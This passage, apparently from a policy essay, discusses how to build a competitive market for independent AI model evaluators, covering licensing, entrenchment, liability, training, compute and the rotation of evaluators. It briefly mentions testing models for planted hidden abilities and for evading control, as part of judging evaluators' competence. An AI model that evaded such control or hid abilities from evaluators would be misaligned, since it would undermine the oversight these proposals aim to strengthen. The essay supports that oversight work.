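AI evaluation could also become concentrated in a few large firms. A secure office, insurance and staff vetting cost much the same whether an evaluator has one client or ten, which gives large firms an advantage. A big consultancy could meet these costs immediately and buy smaller evaluators for their expertise. This might increase the number of tests while reducing the number of organisations that decide how to test. That reduction would be tolerable for routine checks of company procedures, but the loss of different methods would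 be more serious for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Licensing and today's evaluators

Buyers need a way to recognise a competent evaluator. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. An impressive LinkedIn profile does not show that somebody has ever evaluated a system. A licence could replace some of the personal recommendations buyers now rely on, and a regulator could withdraw it after bad work.

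Critics object that licensing may entrench today's evaluators. The regulator needs advice on how to define competence, and existing evaluators have the most to offer. If they define it as several years of testing frontier models, newcomers cannot qualify, because only developers and existing evaluators can provide that experience. The licensed group would then reproduce the same methods and ties to developers.

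The new laws partly support this objection. California's agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may also consult universities, unions and consumer groups, but the law does not guarantee them a place. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom, which could gain influence from the arrangement it proposed, warns that the largest incumbents may define the field if the assurance community does not organise. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, which at least lets a new firm qualify by hiring specialists as contractors.

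AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence requirements, presumably because they already follow their own profession's rules. The exemption avoids duplication and could bring experienced auditors into the field quickly. But the profession's rules were written for financial statements, and accounting firms often sell clients many other services.

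Licensing by subject would reduce the danger of entrenchment. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes designating evaluators for defined kinds of work, so an organisation approved to evaluate classroom tutors would not automatically be allowed to test hacking ability. A group of biologists could then qualify for biology tests without expertise in network security. Small evaluators could work together under one accountable lead. The regulator should also judge applicants by whether they can find abilities planted in a model, not by their years in the field. A new method could then qualify even if no established evaluator uses it.

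The body that licenses testers should not compete with them. The same paper recommends that the oversight body conduct no evaluations itself. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would instead make CAISI, which also tests models, the main licensing body. CAISI's expertise would help it judge applicants, but it might prefer those who test as it does. Congress could separate licensing from testing within the Commerce Department, or give licensing to a new body, which would have to hire from the same small pool of experts.

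The oversight body must also check evaluators' work after licensing them. It could re-examine a random sample of evaluations, the most important ones, and any that drew credible complaints. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation. Such checks are expensive, but without them a licence shows only that an evaluator was competent when it applied.

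Legal liability also affects whether new evaluators enter the market. Fathom points out that nobody knows who would be responsible if a system passed an evaluation and later caused harm. A small evaluator could face a claim many times larger than its income. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would encourage new firms but also protect careless ones. Limiting damages and requiring insurance would let small evaluators enter the market while still giving them a reason to work carefully.

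### Training and computing power

Fathom divides the field's experts into those who know how to weigh evidence and stay independent of a client, and those who know how AI systems fail. It quotes Brown, who wrote that the assurance profession and the AI policy community have yet to engage fully with each other's work. Courses could teach each group some of the other's skills, but trainees also need supervised practice on real models. A public grant could pay for METR or a government institute to take several trainees each year, on condition that the trainees later work for other evaluators or start their own organizations. Trainees at METR would still learn its methods, so some of the money should go to universities and security firms that work differently.

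Public computing power would help most with models that anyone can download. Outsiders could use it to build the validation experiments that the field lacks. They would not need the developer's permission, and a university could repeat the work. For closed models, a law could require the developer to provide a fixed amount of computing power for testing. Evaluators could then run more tests in parallel, and the developer could not reduce their allowance after an unfavorable result.

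### Rotating the assignments

Licensing and training would make more evaluators available, but a developer could still keep choosing the same one. A regulator or the administrator of a pooled fund could assign evaluators instead, and change them at fixed intervals. American law already requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change the audit firm itself after ten years.

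The main objection to changing evaluators is that each new team has to learn the developer's systems, but this may take less time than it seems. Suppose each of the six developers changes evaluator every two years, which makes three changes a year, and each new team of six people spends three weeks learning. The total is 54 person-weeks a year, slightly more than the work of one full-time evaluator. Even if learning took three times as long, it would take up the work of fewer than four full-time evaluators.

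Rotating evaluators would spread working knowledge of frontier models among more organisations than a permanent arrangement with one evaluator would. It would also let each team check whether its predecessor had missed something. Developers could reasonably object that more outsiders would learn their secrets, so every team would need the same vetting and security rules.

Strict rotation is difficult in fields with only one or two strong teams. If METR were the best evaluator of models that evade control, rotation would sometimes replace it with a weaker team. The regulator could instead rotate the organisation that leads the assessment and writes the conclusions, and let METR stay on as a specialist. A second team could work beside it, learn the developer's systems and take over the specialist role once it had found known faults in test models about as reliably as METR.
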